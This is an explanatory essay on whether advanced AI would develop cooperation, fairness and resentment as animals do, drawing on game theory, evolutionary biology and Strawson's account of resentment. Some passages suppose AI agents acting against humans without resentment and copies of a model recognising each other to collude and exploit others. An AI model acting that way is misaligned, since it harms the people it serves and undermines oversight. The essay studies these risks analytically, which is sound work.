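# Whether advanced AI would develop cooperation, fairness and resentment as animals do, and whether this could turn it against humans

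## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Many animals cooperate by grooming one another, hunting together and sharing food, and some strike back at a partner that cheats. A few seem to protest at unequal treatment, as capuchin monkeys appeared to do in a well-known experiment when a neighbour got grapes and they got cucumber. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do more and more work on their own, among people and other AI systems, so they face similar situations, in which partners may help or cheat, gains have to be divided and people get in the way. The question is whether a sufficiently advanced AI would come to respond as these animals do, and whether that could turn it against humans. It involves evolutionary biology, game theory and philosophy as much as computer science.

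The question has three parts: whether an advanced AI would cooperate and care about fairness, whether it would resent those who wrong it, and whether either of these would lead it to act against people. Answering one part does not settle the others. A shopkeeper can deal honestly with customers and bear no grudge against those who go elsewhere. A man can resent his brother for thirty years without ever harming him. And a company can try to ruin a competitor even though nobody on its board dislikes the people who run it.

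### Cooperation, fairness and harm

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as an animal, a person or an AI system. An agent *cooperates* when it gives up something, such as time or effort, in a way that benefits another or the group, as a flatmate does by cleaning a shared oven. *Reciprocity* is answering help with help (positive), such as cooking for a flatmate who cooked yesterday, or harm with harm (negative), such as hiding the coffee from a flatmate who finished the milk.

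*Inequity aversion* is a willingness to give something up because another receives more, or less, than oneself. For example, an employee who was content with her salary may resign, with no other job lined up, after learning that a colleague earns more for the same work. Someone who gives away part of a bonus because a colleague got none also shows inequity aversion.

*Retaliation* means harming an agent because it harmed you, whatever the motive. A supermarket manager who bans a shoplifter retaliates, though he may only be following a policy. *Spite* is a readiness to accept a loss in order to make someone worse off who has done no wrong. An example is risking a fine to scratch a stranger's new car because it is nicer than your own. *Hostility* is acting against someone's interests on purpose. Like a hostile takeover, it need not involve any emotion.

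*Collective welfare* is the well-being of a group's members, combined by a stated rule, and the choice of rule matters. For example, a new road might save fifty thousand drivers ten minutes a day but force twenty families out of their homes. The road may well raise collective welfare if the rule is to add up gains and losses, but probably not if the rule gives priority to whoever ends up worst off.

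### A test for resentment

*Resentment* is a lasting negative attitude toward a particular agent. It arises from a perceived wrong and inclines the holder to retaliate, even when retaliating also harms the holder. For example, an office worker might resent a colleague who presents her analysis to the board as his own. An observer can look for signs of each part of this definition.

1. There is a perceived wrong. Mara believes that he did it knowingly. If she finds out that an assistant left her name off the slides by mistake, her resentment of him should lift.
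2. There is a named target. Her anger attaches to him, and not to the office in general or to a bad week.
3. The attitude persists. Four months later, on an unrelated project, she still holds it against him.
4. She is ready to pay in order to retaliate. She turns down a joint project that would have helped her own career, because it would have helped his.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply, because an agent may accept a loss now for a later gain. A shop that spends more on prosecuting a thief than the goods were worth may be trying to deter other thieves, and a coldly calculating agent would do the same. So the agent must not expect to recover the loss, which is easiest to see when it will never meet its target again and nobody is watching. An agent that meets only some of the conditions may still retaliate and may still be dangerous, but "resentment" is the wrong word for its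 motive.

The first two parts rely on the account of resentment in P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). In his example, someone treads on my hand, either by accident while trying to help me or in contemptuous disregard of my existence. The pain may be the same, but I will resent it only in the second case. Strawson's resentment is a reaction to the ill will or indifference that an action shows, not just to the injury. This explains why pleas such as "he didn't mean to" or "he was pushed" can reduce resentment even though the injury is the same. It also suggests an experiment to test whether the response changes when the harm stays fixed but the apparent intention varies. For Strawson, to forgive is to forswear resentment once the offender has repudiated the attitude behind the act. He uses "indignation" for offence at a wrong done to someone else, which an AI could in principle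 also show on behalf of other AI systems or people.

Strawson contrasts this with what he calls the objective attitude, in which one sees another person as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. It can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson writes of a person seen this way that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him." This matters for AI because an agent that took a wholly objective view of humans could still fight them without resenting them.

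### Behaviour, inner state and feeling

A sentence such as "the monkey resented it" can refer to three different things: what the animal did, the internal state that made it do so, and what the animal felt, if it felt anything.

Behaviour can look like rule-following even when the psychology behind it is much simpler. In *Human and nonhuman norms*, the philosophers Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024) give the example of Mormon crickets, which march in swarms and eat whatever lies in their way, including any cricket that drops out of the march. This looks like a rule with a severe penalty, but hunger and a tendency to get away from whatever is trying to eat them could be enough to explain it. Andrews and colleagues therefore describe the pattern of behaviour first and treat the psychology behind it as a separate research question.

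Different motives can produce the same behaviour, but observers can tell them apart by when the behaviour stops or weakens. An animal that helps because it expects help in return should stop when its partner stops. One that helps for the sake of its reputation should help less when nobody can see. If an animal keeps helping to its own detriment, unobserved and with no prospect of return, the motive is probably intrinsic. Philosophers similarly distinguish *instrumental* value, which a thing has as a means to something else, from *terminal* value, which it has for its own sake. Most people value money instrumentally and their friends' company terminally. The distinction matters for safety because an AI that treats people fairly only as a means may stop when fairness no longer serves its goals.

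A *functional emotion* is an internal state that affects behaviour as an emotion does, whether or not anything is felt. For example, an AI system would have functional anger if a user's insult caused an internal change that made its replies to that user curter and less helpful on every subject for the rest of the day. Researchers could establish this without settling whether the system is conscious.

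Whether an AI would turn against humans is a question about its behaviour and the internal state behind it. The behaviour does the harm, and understanding the internal state lets people predict when harm will come and what would prevent it. An AI that ruins someone in revenge does the same harm whether or not it feels anything. Felt experience matters for the separate question of what people might owe such a system.

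The reason a trait evolved is different from the mechanism that produces it in the individual. Humans evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, but the same taste leads people to drink diet cola, which supplies almost none. Revenge may work in the same way. It could have spread among animals because it deterred cheats, while each animal retaliates from an urge to get even, whether or not there is anyone to deter. Showing that retaliation is useful therefore doesn't show whether an AI would have this urge or would only work out case by case whether retaliating would help. An AI that calculated would stop retaliating once it expected no benefit, but one with the urge might continue.

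### Four games

Most of the theory and many of the experiments use a few simple games. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Commonly used payoffs are as follows, with yours first and the other player's second:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

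The four numbers have standard names: the temptation to defect (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S = 0). What makes the game a dilemma is the order T > R > P > S. If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, the same holds for the other player, and so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. ("Punishment" here is only the label of a payoff; nobody need be punishing anybody.)

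The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) attributes an early version of the dilemma to David Hume, who described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither trusts the other to help in return, so both lose their harvests. One of Hume's farmers has to go first, whereas players in the standard version choose at the same time, but the problem is the same. It doesn't depend on selfishness, because the payoffs measure whatever each player is trying to achieve. Two charities with different causes can face it, and so could two AI systems whose goals have nothing to do with their own survival.

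In the *repeated* game, the same players meet again and remember what happened, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. If two perfectly rational players, each sure of the other's rationality, know that round 100 is the last, both will defect in it because no later round can follow. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists usually avoid this result by leaving the end open. After each round, the players meet for another with probability *w*, called the *continuation probability*. The average number of rounds is then 1/(1 − *w*), which is two when *w* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Theorists also usually require that R be more than half of T + S, as it is here (3 against 2.5), so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.

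The best-known strategy for the repeated game is *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It is pure reciprocity. It retaliates without resentment, since it cooperates again after a single cooperative move from the other player.

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum, say £10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept an offer of £1, since £1 is more than nothing. A player who refuses it gives up £1 and makes the proposer lose £9, which could express inequity aversion, anger at the proposer, or a wish to be seen as someone who doesn't take bad offers. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first laboratory experiment with the game.

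The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. Four players each receive £10 and can put any part of it into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. A player gets back only 50p for each pound they contribute, so each does better by keeping the money. Yet if everyone contributes everything, each ends with £20, compared with £10 if nobody contributes. A free rider among three full contributors ends with £25, and the other three with £15 each. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, studied a version in which players could punish free riders at a cost to themselves and with no material benefit. That design comes close to the fourth part of the test for resentment, though it does not by itself show whether the attitude lasts.

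### How a language model is made and becomes an agent

Most of the recent experiments concern AI systems called *language models*. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece, roughly a word or part of a word. Billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, determine these probabilities.

Developers first set the weights by *pretraining*. They run the model on an enormous collection of text, such as books, websites, forum threads and computer code. The model predicts each next word, and the developers adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The text contains many quarrels, apologies and acts of revenge, so the model is trained to predict those too.

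The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, which usually follows some practice on examples of good answers. The model produces whole answers or attempts at a task, and these get scores from people who compare two answers, from another model that imitates such people, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes a motive into the model at either stage. Training selects for behaviour, much as evolution did in animals, and more than one internal mechanism could produce the behaviour that scores well.

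To turn a language model into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that gives it *tools*. The model writes a command, for instance to search the web, run some code or send an email. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input text. The model then chooses its next step, and this repeats until the task is finished. The agent's memory consists of that running text, plus any notes that the program saves and loads later. In ordinary use, the model's weights do not change between conversations. So if an agent of this kind comes to dislike a particular user on Monday, the dislike will last until Tuesday only if the text or the notes carry it over, which depends on how people build the system as well as on the model.

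### Four positions

Some argue that any sufficiently capable agent would develop cooperation, fairness and retaliation because they follow from the logic of repeated interaction. Others hold that these responses are specific to evolved animals and that an AI without such a history has no reason to share them. A third view, specific to language models, is that they learn these responses, including resentment, from the human writing developers train them on. A fourth view is that resentment is irrelevant, because an AI that serves collective welfare could deliberately harm people without resenting them.

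## The case that capable agents will arrive at cooperation and fairness

The first of these positions grew out of a problem in biology. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, so an animal that gives up food or takes risks for an unrelated one should lose out to one that doesn't. Yet large fish usually don't eat the small cleaner fish that pick parasites out of their mouths. The biologist Trivers (1971) argued in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* that selection can favour such behaviour when help tends to be returned. Suppose a favour takes the giver an hour and saves the receiver a day. Two individuals who trade such favours both gain, and a cheat loses out once its partners stop helping it.

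Trivers applied the model to cleaning partnerships, the warning cries of birds and people. He explained much of human emotional life as a way of regulating the exchange of favours. This included friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust, suspicion and some kinds of guilt, as well as dislike and "moralistic aggression".

The political scientist Robert Axelrod recalled in *Citation Classic Commentary* (1992) that he came to the same problem through his worries about international politics, especially nuclear war. He invited other researchers to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit for tat, the copying strategy, won. It won again in a second tournament, whose entrants knew the result of the first. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists the four properties that Axelrod found in successful entries: they never defected first,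 they retaliated, they forgave opponents that went back to cooperating, and their behavior was easy for opponents to understand.

Tit for tat won on total score, though it never outscored an opponent in a match. It copies the other player's last move, so it can't defect more often than the other player does, and it finishes each match level or slightly behind. It won because it settled into steady cooperation with any program that also cooperated, while the aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

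Axelrod then worked with the biologist William Hamilton to turn this result into a theory. In *The evolution of cooperation*, Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) claimed that reciprocity can get started in a population where nobody cooperates, do well against many other strategies, and resist invasion once established. They meant the theory to cover bacteria as well as primates, so it can't depend on intelligence.

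### When tit for tat resists invasion

A strategy resists invasion if a newcomer using a different strategy cannot score higher than a population in which everyone uses the original one. Whether tit for tat resists invasion depends on *w*, the probability that the same two players will meet again.

With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 in every round. If each round is followed by another with probability *w*, the second round adds 3*w* to a player's expected total, the third adds 3*w*², and so on. The expected total is therefore 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

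Now suppose that a newcomer always defects. It earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) in all. It does no better than the residents if

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 1/2.

A cleverer newcomer defects, cooperates once to regain the residents' cooperation, and then defects again. It scores 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − *w*²). The residents can resist it if their own total, 3/(1 − *w*), is at least as large. This requires 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, so *w* must be at least 2/3.

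Only two rival strategies need checking: defecting every time, and alternating between defection and cooperation. Tit for tat remembers only your last move, so you face the same choice each time it is about to cooperate, and likewise each time it is about to defect. If defecting against it is worthwhile at all, one of these two strategies is therefore the best plan. In general, *w* must be at least the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S) to rule both out. The top of each fraction is the immediate gain from a defection, and the bottom is what a player loses in a round of retaliation, by continuing to defect in the first case and by making peace in the second. With these payoffs the larger fraction is 2/3, so each pair must play at least three rounds on average. Axelrod calls this requirement a long enough "shadow of the future".

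### How reciprocity gets started

A population of constant defectors also resists invasion by a single newcomer, whatever the value of *w*. A lone tit-for-tat player earns 0 in its first round with each defector and 1 in each round afterwards, while the defectors earn 1 in every round with each other. Cooperation therefore cannot spread from a single newcomer.

Axelrod and Hamilton answered that newcomers may arrive in a cluster, such as a family or a group of neighbours, and play some of their games with one another. If *w*, the probability that two players meet again after each round, is 0.9, defectors score 10 against each other over an average game. A tit-for-tat player scores 9 against a defector but 30 against another tit-for-tat player. If a fraction *p* of its games are with its own kind, it averages 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*), which exceeds 10 when *p* is greater than 1/21. So tit-for-tat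 players can spread among defectors even if they meet each other in just 5% of their games.

Clustering helps reciprocators invade a population of defectors, but it doesn't help defectors invade a tit-for-tat population. A defector in a cluster earns 14 points from each tit-for-tat player and 10 from each fellow defector, while the tit-for-tat players earn 30 from each other.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

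So far, every player has done what it intended, but real agents make mistakes and misread what others did. The table shows two tit-for-tat players, Ann and Ben, after Ann defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | cooperates | defects (slip) | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Ben | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |

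Ben retaliates in round 3, just as Ann returns to cooperation. Ann then retaliates in round 4, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each now averages 2.5 a round instead of 3, and only another mistake can end the pattern. That mistake is as likely to lead to constant mutual defection as to restore cooperation. Over a long enough game, even very rare mistakes bring their average down to 2.25, the same as if each chose every move by coin toss.

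*Generous tit for tat*, which the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund studied, deals with this by sometimes forgiving a defection. It always cooperates after cooperation, and it cooperates after a defection with probability *g*. Too much forgiveness would invite exploitation. In a long game, one defection against a generous player gains you 2 (5 instead of 3). If you then go back to cooperating, you lose 3 in the next round with probability 1 − *g*. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if 2 ≤ 3(1 − *g*), so *g* can be at most 1/3. (Deterring someone who always defects only requires *g* to be at most 1/2, which is a looser limit.) If both players use *g* = 1/3, an accidental defection leads on average to two more before cooperation resumes.

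Generous players do badly while defectors are common. According to Discover magazine's account of Nowak and Sigmund's work, nice strategies depended on harsher ones that later disappeared. Cooperation also requires errors to be fairly rare. For players who take turns to help and remember one round, *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* gives the limit on the error rate as ½(1 − *c*/*b*), where *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the recipient gains. If the recipient gains three times what the helper loses, this kind of cooperation can't last once a third of moves go wrong.

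Tit for tat has another weakness. In a tit-for-tat population where no one makes mistakes, players who cooperate unconditionally earn exactly as much as everyone else, so they can become more common by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them and spread.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, found a rule that avoids both problems. They ran evolutionary simulations, with mutation and selection, of many strategies that acted partly at random. *Win-stay, lose-shift*, which they called Pavlov, was unexpectedly successful. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. If Ann slips against Ben under this rule, she earns 5 and defects again, while Ben earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, both switch, and they are cooperating again by round 4. Against an unconditional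 cooperator, a Pavlov player that slips once goes unpunished and keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading by drift, but most people would not call it fair.

Win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable to constant defectors because it cooperates with them every second round. The defector then earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, which is the same as the reward for mutual cooperation. To resist defectors, the rule therefore needs a somewhat higher reward for mutual cooperation than the standard payoffs provide. If that reward were 4, the rule would resist them whenever *w* was at least 1/3.

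### Reputation and fair offers

Two agents that never meet again can still have reasons to treat each other well, if others hear about it. Biologists call this *indirect reciprocity*. I help you, and someone else helps me because I have a reputation for helping. Suppose agents help everyone except known free riders, who accept help but don't give it. In each round of giving and receiving, a helper gains *b* − *c*, where *b* is the benefit of being helped and *c* is the cost of helping. A free rider avoids the cost but receives help only from those who don't know its reputation. If each potential helper knows it with probability *q*, the free rider gains (1 − *q*)*b* on average, so helping is at least as good when *q* is at least *c*/*b*. When help is worth four times its cost, reputations need to be known only a quarter of the time.

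*How cooperative behaviour could make artificial intelligence more human* (Whitaker, 2016) describes hundreds of thousands of simulated games in which randomly paired players decided whether to donate. Evolution favoured players who gave to those with a reputation at least as good as their own. Whitaker thinks this should inform the design of driverless cars and drones, which will have to decide how generous to be with strangers.

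Reputation may also explain fairness. In the ultimatum game, people usually offer 40 to 50% of the sum, and about half refuse offers below 30%. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) examines when evolution would produce this pattern.

Their simplest version allows only two offers, such as £4 or £1 out of £10. When players know nothing about each other's past, a population of fair players, who offer £4 and refuse £1, breaks down in two steps. First, players who offer £4 but would accept £1 can spread by chance, because they earn as much as the fair players while nobody offers £1. Then players who offer £1 spread by profiting from those who accept it. The same kind of drift undermines tit for tat.

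The result changes when proposers sometimes learn what a responder has accepted before. Soft players known to accept £1 then receive lower offers, so being soft is a disadvantage and the first step no longer happens. If this information lowers the average offer to soft players by £1, fair players can take over a population with only two types, themselves and players who offer and accept £1. They do so whenever they start with more than 30% of the population.

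Nowak and colleagues also simulated 100 players who could choose any offer and any minimum demand. When players had no information about earlier deals, offers and demands both fell close to zero. As more players heard about each accepted deal, both rose towards half, and this did not require any two players to meet more than once.

The near-equal split in this model depends on excluding players who demand more as responders than they would keep for themselves as proposers. Nowak and colleagues found that without this restriction, a responder whose demands are fully known gains enough bargaining power to hold out for almost the whole sum. The simulations are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that strategy alone produces fairness, because a rough idea of equal treatment was built into the model from the start.

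### Caring about equality for its own sake

Refusing a low offer in this model is an investment, since the player loses a little now and gets better offers later. But people also refuse low offers from strangers in one-off experiments. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, therefore described a player to whom inequality matters directly. If *x* is the player's own payoff and *y* the other player's, then the player's *utility*, the quantity it tries to maximise, is

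U = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0).

The envy weight α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β measures how much it minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because people generally dislike being worse off more than being better off. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1.

A responder with an envy weight of α = 1 would refuse an offer of 3 out of 10 units. The proposer would keep 7, so accepting is worth 3 − (7 − 3) = −1 to the responder, while refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0. The same responder would accept an offer of 4, which is worth 4 − (6 − 4) = 2. Any offer *s* up to 5 is worth *s* − (10 − 2*s*) = 3*s* − 10, so this responder refuses anything below 3.33. For other envy weights, the lowest acceptable share is α/(1 + 2α), which is a fifth when α is 1/3 and approaches a half as α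 grows.

This is fairly close to how people behave. Across the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71% of offers gave the responder between 40 and 50% of the sum, and fewer than 4% gave less than 20%. Offers were similar even in an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months of the participants' income.

The same model predicts when fairness disappears. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment, run in four countries, in which nine people made competing offers to a single responder. Within five or six rounds the responder was getting practically everything. Their model predicts this outcome however much the players dislike having less or more than others. Proposers who dislike inequality can't prevent it by holding back, because someone else will make the deal, so they might as well outbid the others. The same could happen when many AI agents bid for one contract, even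 if each of them cared about fairness.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula treats fairness as something an agent values for its own sake, while in the reputation model it is only a means to other ends. The formula does not explain why an agent would have such a value. It also leaves out intentions, as Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge. A responder who followed it would object just as much to a low offer drawn by lottery as to one a person chose, so the objection would not be resentment in Strawson's sense.

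### What carries over to AI

Genes, bodies and feelings don't appear in these derivations. The condition for tit for tat contains four payoffs and a probability, and it holds for anything that has those payoffs. Nowak and colleagues allow for strategies to spread through imitation as well as inheritance. An agent capable of doing the arithmetic could also choose to reciprocate because it calculates that this benefits it, without having evolved to do so. This is the core of the claim that capable agents will converge on cooperation whatever they are made of.

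The claim holds only if the AI systems' situation resembles the models. They would have to meet five conditions.

1. They meet the same partners repeatedly, or news of their conduct reaches future partners. An agent that settles one refund with a customer it will never deal with again has neither reason to behave well.
2. They can recognise each other. This is harder for software than for monkeys, since someone can restart a cheating agent under a new name. Conversely, a thousand copies of one model might share a single reputation.
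3. They remember what happened. For a language-model agent, this depends on the notes it keeps between tasks.
4. They have something to lose. Retaliation deters only an agent whose goals depend on what the other side does next.
5. Better-paying strategies become more common, whether because training strengthens them, because companies keep the versions that perform well, or because the agents work them out. Whether learning algorithms do find reciprocity in practice is a question for experiments.

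Some writers have gone further and concluded that an AI living among people would acquire a moral sense. Slate's *Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve* (2016) argues that a machine must be able to want things before it can threaten anyone, and that wanting requires feeling. Once a machine wants things, it can be rewarded and punished, including by people who object to its behaviour. The essay concludes that to survive in a world humans dominate, the machine will have to learn that some things are right and others wrong.

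The essay then borrows the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of the "escalator of reason". If I claim more nuts than you, you will ask why, and I have to give a reason that applies to others too. Over generations, this widens the circle of those whose interests count. The essay extends the process to AI systems, which would have to bargain with humans for what they need. It also quotes the futurist John Smart, who expects AIs to be "vastly more responsible, regulated, and self-restrained than human beings."

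The first premise has become harder to defend. Language-model agents already pursue goals and look for ways around obstacles, and people built them without first establishing that they feel anything. The step from punishment to morality is also doubtful. An agent that people punish for stealing has a reason not to steal where they can catch it. But it may know that they consider stealing wrong and still treat this only as a fact about them, without taking it as a reason to avoid stealing. The escalator argument works only if the person with fewer nuts can insist on an answer, so it also weakens if AI systems become much more powerful than people.

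### Too many stable outcomes

Even when all five conditions hold, cooperation is only one of the possible results. Constant defection is stable in the repeated game for every value of *w*. If *w* is high enough, almost any division of the gains can be stable too, provided each player gets more than it would from permanent mutual defection (a result known as the folk theorem).

Suppose Ben always cooperates, Ann cooperates every other round, and each will defect forever if the other breaks this pattern. Ann averages 4 a round and Ben 1.5. With *w* = 0.9, neither can gain by breaking the pattern, because permanent defection would leave Ben with 1. Two perfectly rational agents could therefore settle into a pattern that most people would call exploitation.

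Supporters of the argument can reply that some stable outcomes are easier to reach than others. Suppose a population contains only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, who meet at random. If *w*, the chance that a pair plays another round, is 0.9, tit for tat spreads when it starts with more than 1/17 of the population, and defection spreads when it starts with less. If *w* is 2/3, the threshold rises to a third. Cooperation therefore spreads from a wider range of starting populations than defection in both cases, but the margin depends on how long relationships last.

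Simulations with more strategies give less consistent results. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that evolution could end in either cooperation or defection, depending on factors such as the mutation rate, how quickly players were replaced and how much they remembered. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every setting. Sigmund himself told *Discover* that he didn't want to give the impression that generous cooperation was the usual outcome.

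### Extortion

A more troubling result is that one player can fix the relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other does (Press and Dyson, 2012, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*). For example, an extortioner can keep its average gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 at three times the other player's.

With the standard payoffs, a simple rule achieves this. The extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it cooperated and the other defected, 7/26 after it defected and the other cooperated, and never after mutual defection. The victim's best response is to cooperate every time. The victim then averages about 1.91 a round, 0.91 above the baseline, and the extortioner about 3.73, 2.73 above it. Fighting back hurts the extortioner more than the victim, but the victim still earns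 less than it would by giving in. A player that only adjusts its behaviour to earn more will therefore give in. A victim that understands the scheme can refuse in the hope of better terms, like a responder turning down £1, and a reputation for anger might make that refusal more credible.

In evolving populations, however, extortion tends to become less successful as it spreads. When two extortioners of this kind meet, each insists on three times the other's gain, and only scores of 1 and 1 satisfy both. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found that fairly ordinary strategies outcompete those of Press and Dyson's type, which evolve into less coercive ones. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found generous strategies in the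 same mathematical family that forgive defectors and, in all but the smallest populations, can replace any non-cooperative member of the family.

The exception for small populations could matter, since a few companies might supply most of the world's AI agents. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a cooperative strategy that may cope with this. It bases each move on the previous three rounds, and it resisted replacement in populations of any size.

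A harder problem is that, as Adami and Hintze found, extortion can be stable if extortioners can identify each other, because they can then cooperate among themselves and exploit everyone else. Such recognition can evolve without anyone designing it. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) bred strategies to survive in competition with 164 others, and some developed "handshakes", opening sequences of moves by which they detected their own kind. Copies of the same AI model could probably recognise each other much more easily than animals can, since they could compare more than their opening moves.

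## The case that retaliation and resentment come with cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who answers a defection by defecting loses nothing in that round. Punishing someone outside the game often takes more sacrifice. Chasing a thief takes time and may end in injury, and the victim may not be giving the thief any help that could be withdrawn instead. In a public goods game, a player who stops contributing to punish a free rider also hurts everyone who contributed.

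Cooperation in such cases requires cheats to be penalized, and whoever penalizes them has to give something up. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, describe an experiment in which groups of four played twelve rounds of a public goods game. Players contributed more when they could pay to reduce one another's earnings.

### Why a threat to punish may not be credible

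Suppose an exploiter gains 3 by taking something worth 4 to its victim. If the victim retaliates, the exploiter loses 5 and the victim loses another 1. If the exploiter expects retaliation with probability *r*, its expected gain from exploiting is 3 − 5*r*. This is negative only if *r* is above 0.6, so the exploiter will be deterred only if it thinks retaliation is fairly likely.

Suppose that the two will never meet again and nobody else will hear what happened. The victim has already lost 4, and retaliating would raise its loss to 5, so a victim that considers only future consequences does nothing. The exploiter can work this out, so it puts *r* at zero and takes the 3. Threatening retaliation in advance doesn't help, because carrying out the threat would still lose the victim another 1.

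Calculation does support retaliation in a lasting relationship. If the exploiter would otherwise strike at every later meeting, and retaliating once would stop this for good, the victim saves 4*w*/(1 − *w*) on average, where *w* is the chance of each further meeting. When *w* is above 0.2, that saving is greater than the loss of 1 from retaliating. Calculation fails to support retaliation only in cases involving strangers, secret wrongs or final encounters.

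The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions solve this problem. If a victim reliably becomes angry enough to retaliate no matter what it loses, and others know this, *r* is close to 1 and exploiters leave the victim alone. Anger then works as a *commitment device*, something that binds an agent to a later action it would not otherwise choose when the time came. Each act of revenge leaves the agent worse off, but an agent known for its temper seldom has to retaliate.

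This works only if others can recognise the temper. Suppose exploiters recognise an angry victim with probability *q* and otherwise mistake it for a calm one. A calm victim loses 4 every time. An angry victim loses nothing when exploiters recognise its anger and 5 when they don't, or 5(1 − *q*) on average, so it does better than a calm one if *q* is above 0.2. A calm victim that could fake anger would do better still, which is why Frank stressed signs that are hard to fake, such as involuntary facial expressions. Software might instead show a commitment by letting others read its code, without any anger.

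### Three accounts of what anger is for

Trivers proposed three functions for moralistic aggression in his 1971 paper. It stops the injured party from continuing to help someone who doesn't repay, it frightens the cheat into behaving better, and in extreme cases it injures, kills or drives out the cheat. He also explained why people get so angry over minor unfairness. A partner who gives slightly less than a fair share may do so for decades, and the small losses can add up to a large one.

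McCullough and his co-authors treat revenge as a system that evolved to deter harm. In one experiment they describe, a stranger harshly criticised male students' essays. A day later the students could give the critic what they believed were electric shocks, and they chose weaker ones if they expected to swap places with him afterwards. Revenge may also deter onlookers. An argument between two men in the street is twice as likely to turn violent when a third person is present.

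Revenge can also hurt the person who takes it, because it invites counter-revenge and can turn a useful partner into an enemy. McCullough and colleagues therefore propose a second system, forgiveness, which restrains revenge and signals goodwill. Whether a person takes revenge or forgives depends on how likely the offender is to do more harm and how much the relationship is still worth. On this view, revenge is not a disease that forgiveness cures, and people have both systems because each deals with a problem the other leaves unsolved.

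The psychologists Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2009) regard anger as a form of bargaining over the *welfare tradeoff ratio*, which measures how much weight one person gives to another's interests. According to *A neurocomputational variable on welfare tradeoffs*, someone will take a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to you if *b* is greater than the ratio multiplied by *c*. A colleague whose ratio toward you is 0.5 would take something worth 3 to him even if it cost you 5. If you expected him to weigh your interests equally with his own, this would show that he values you less than you thought. In their account, anger then pushes you to threaten harm or withhold help until he raises the ratio.

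This explains why intention matters so much in Strawson's example of the trodden hand: a deliberate injury, unlike an accident, reveals something about the ratio. It also explains why a burden alone need not cause anger. Parents put up with broken nights and tantrums because they never expected a small child to give their interests much weight. *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations* reports replicating every prediction of the bargaining theory that it retested. However, the participants reacted to written scenarios, such as a queue for a public telephone, and people may behave differently when someone has really wronged them.

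### Punishing someone who will never know

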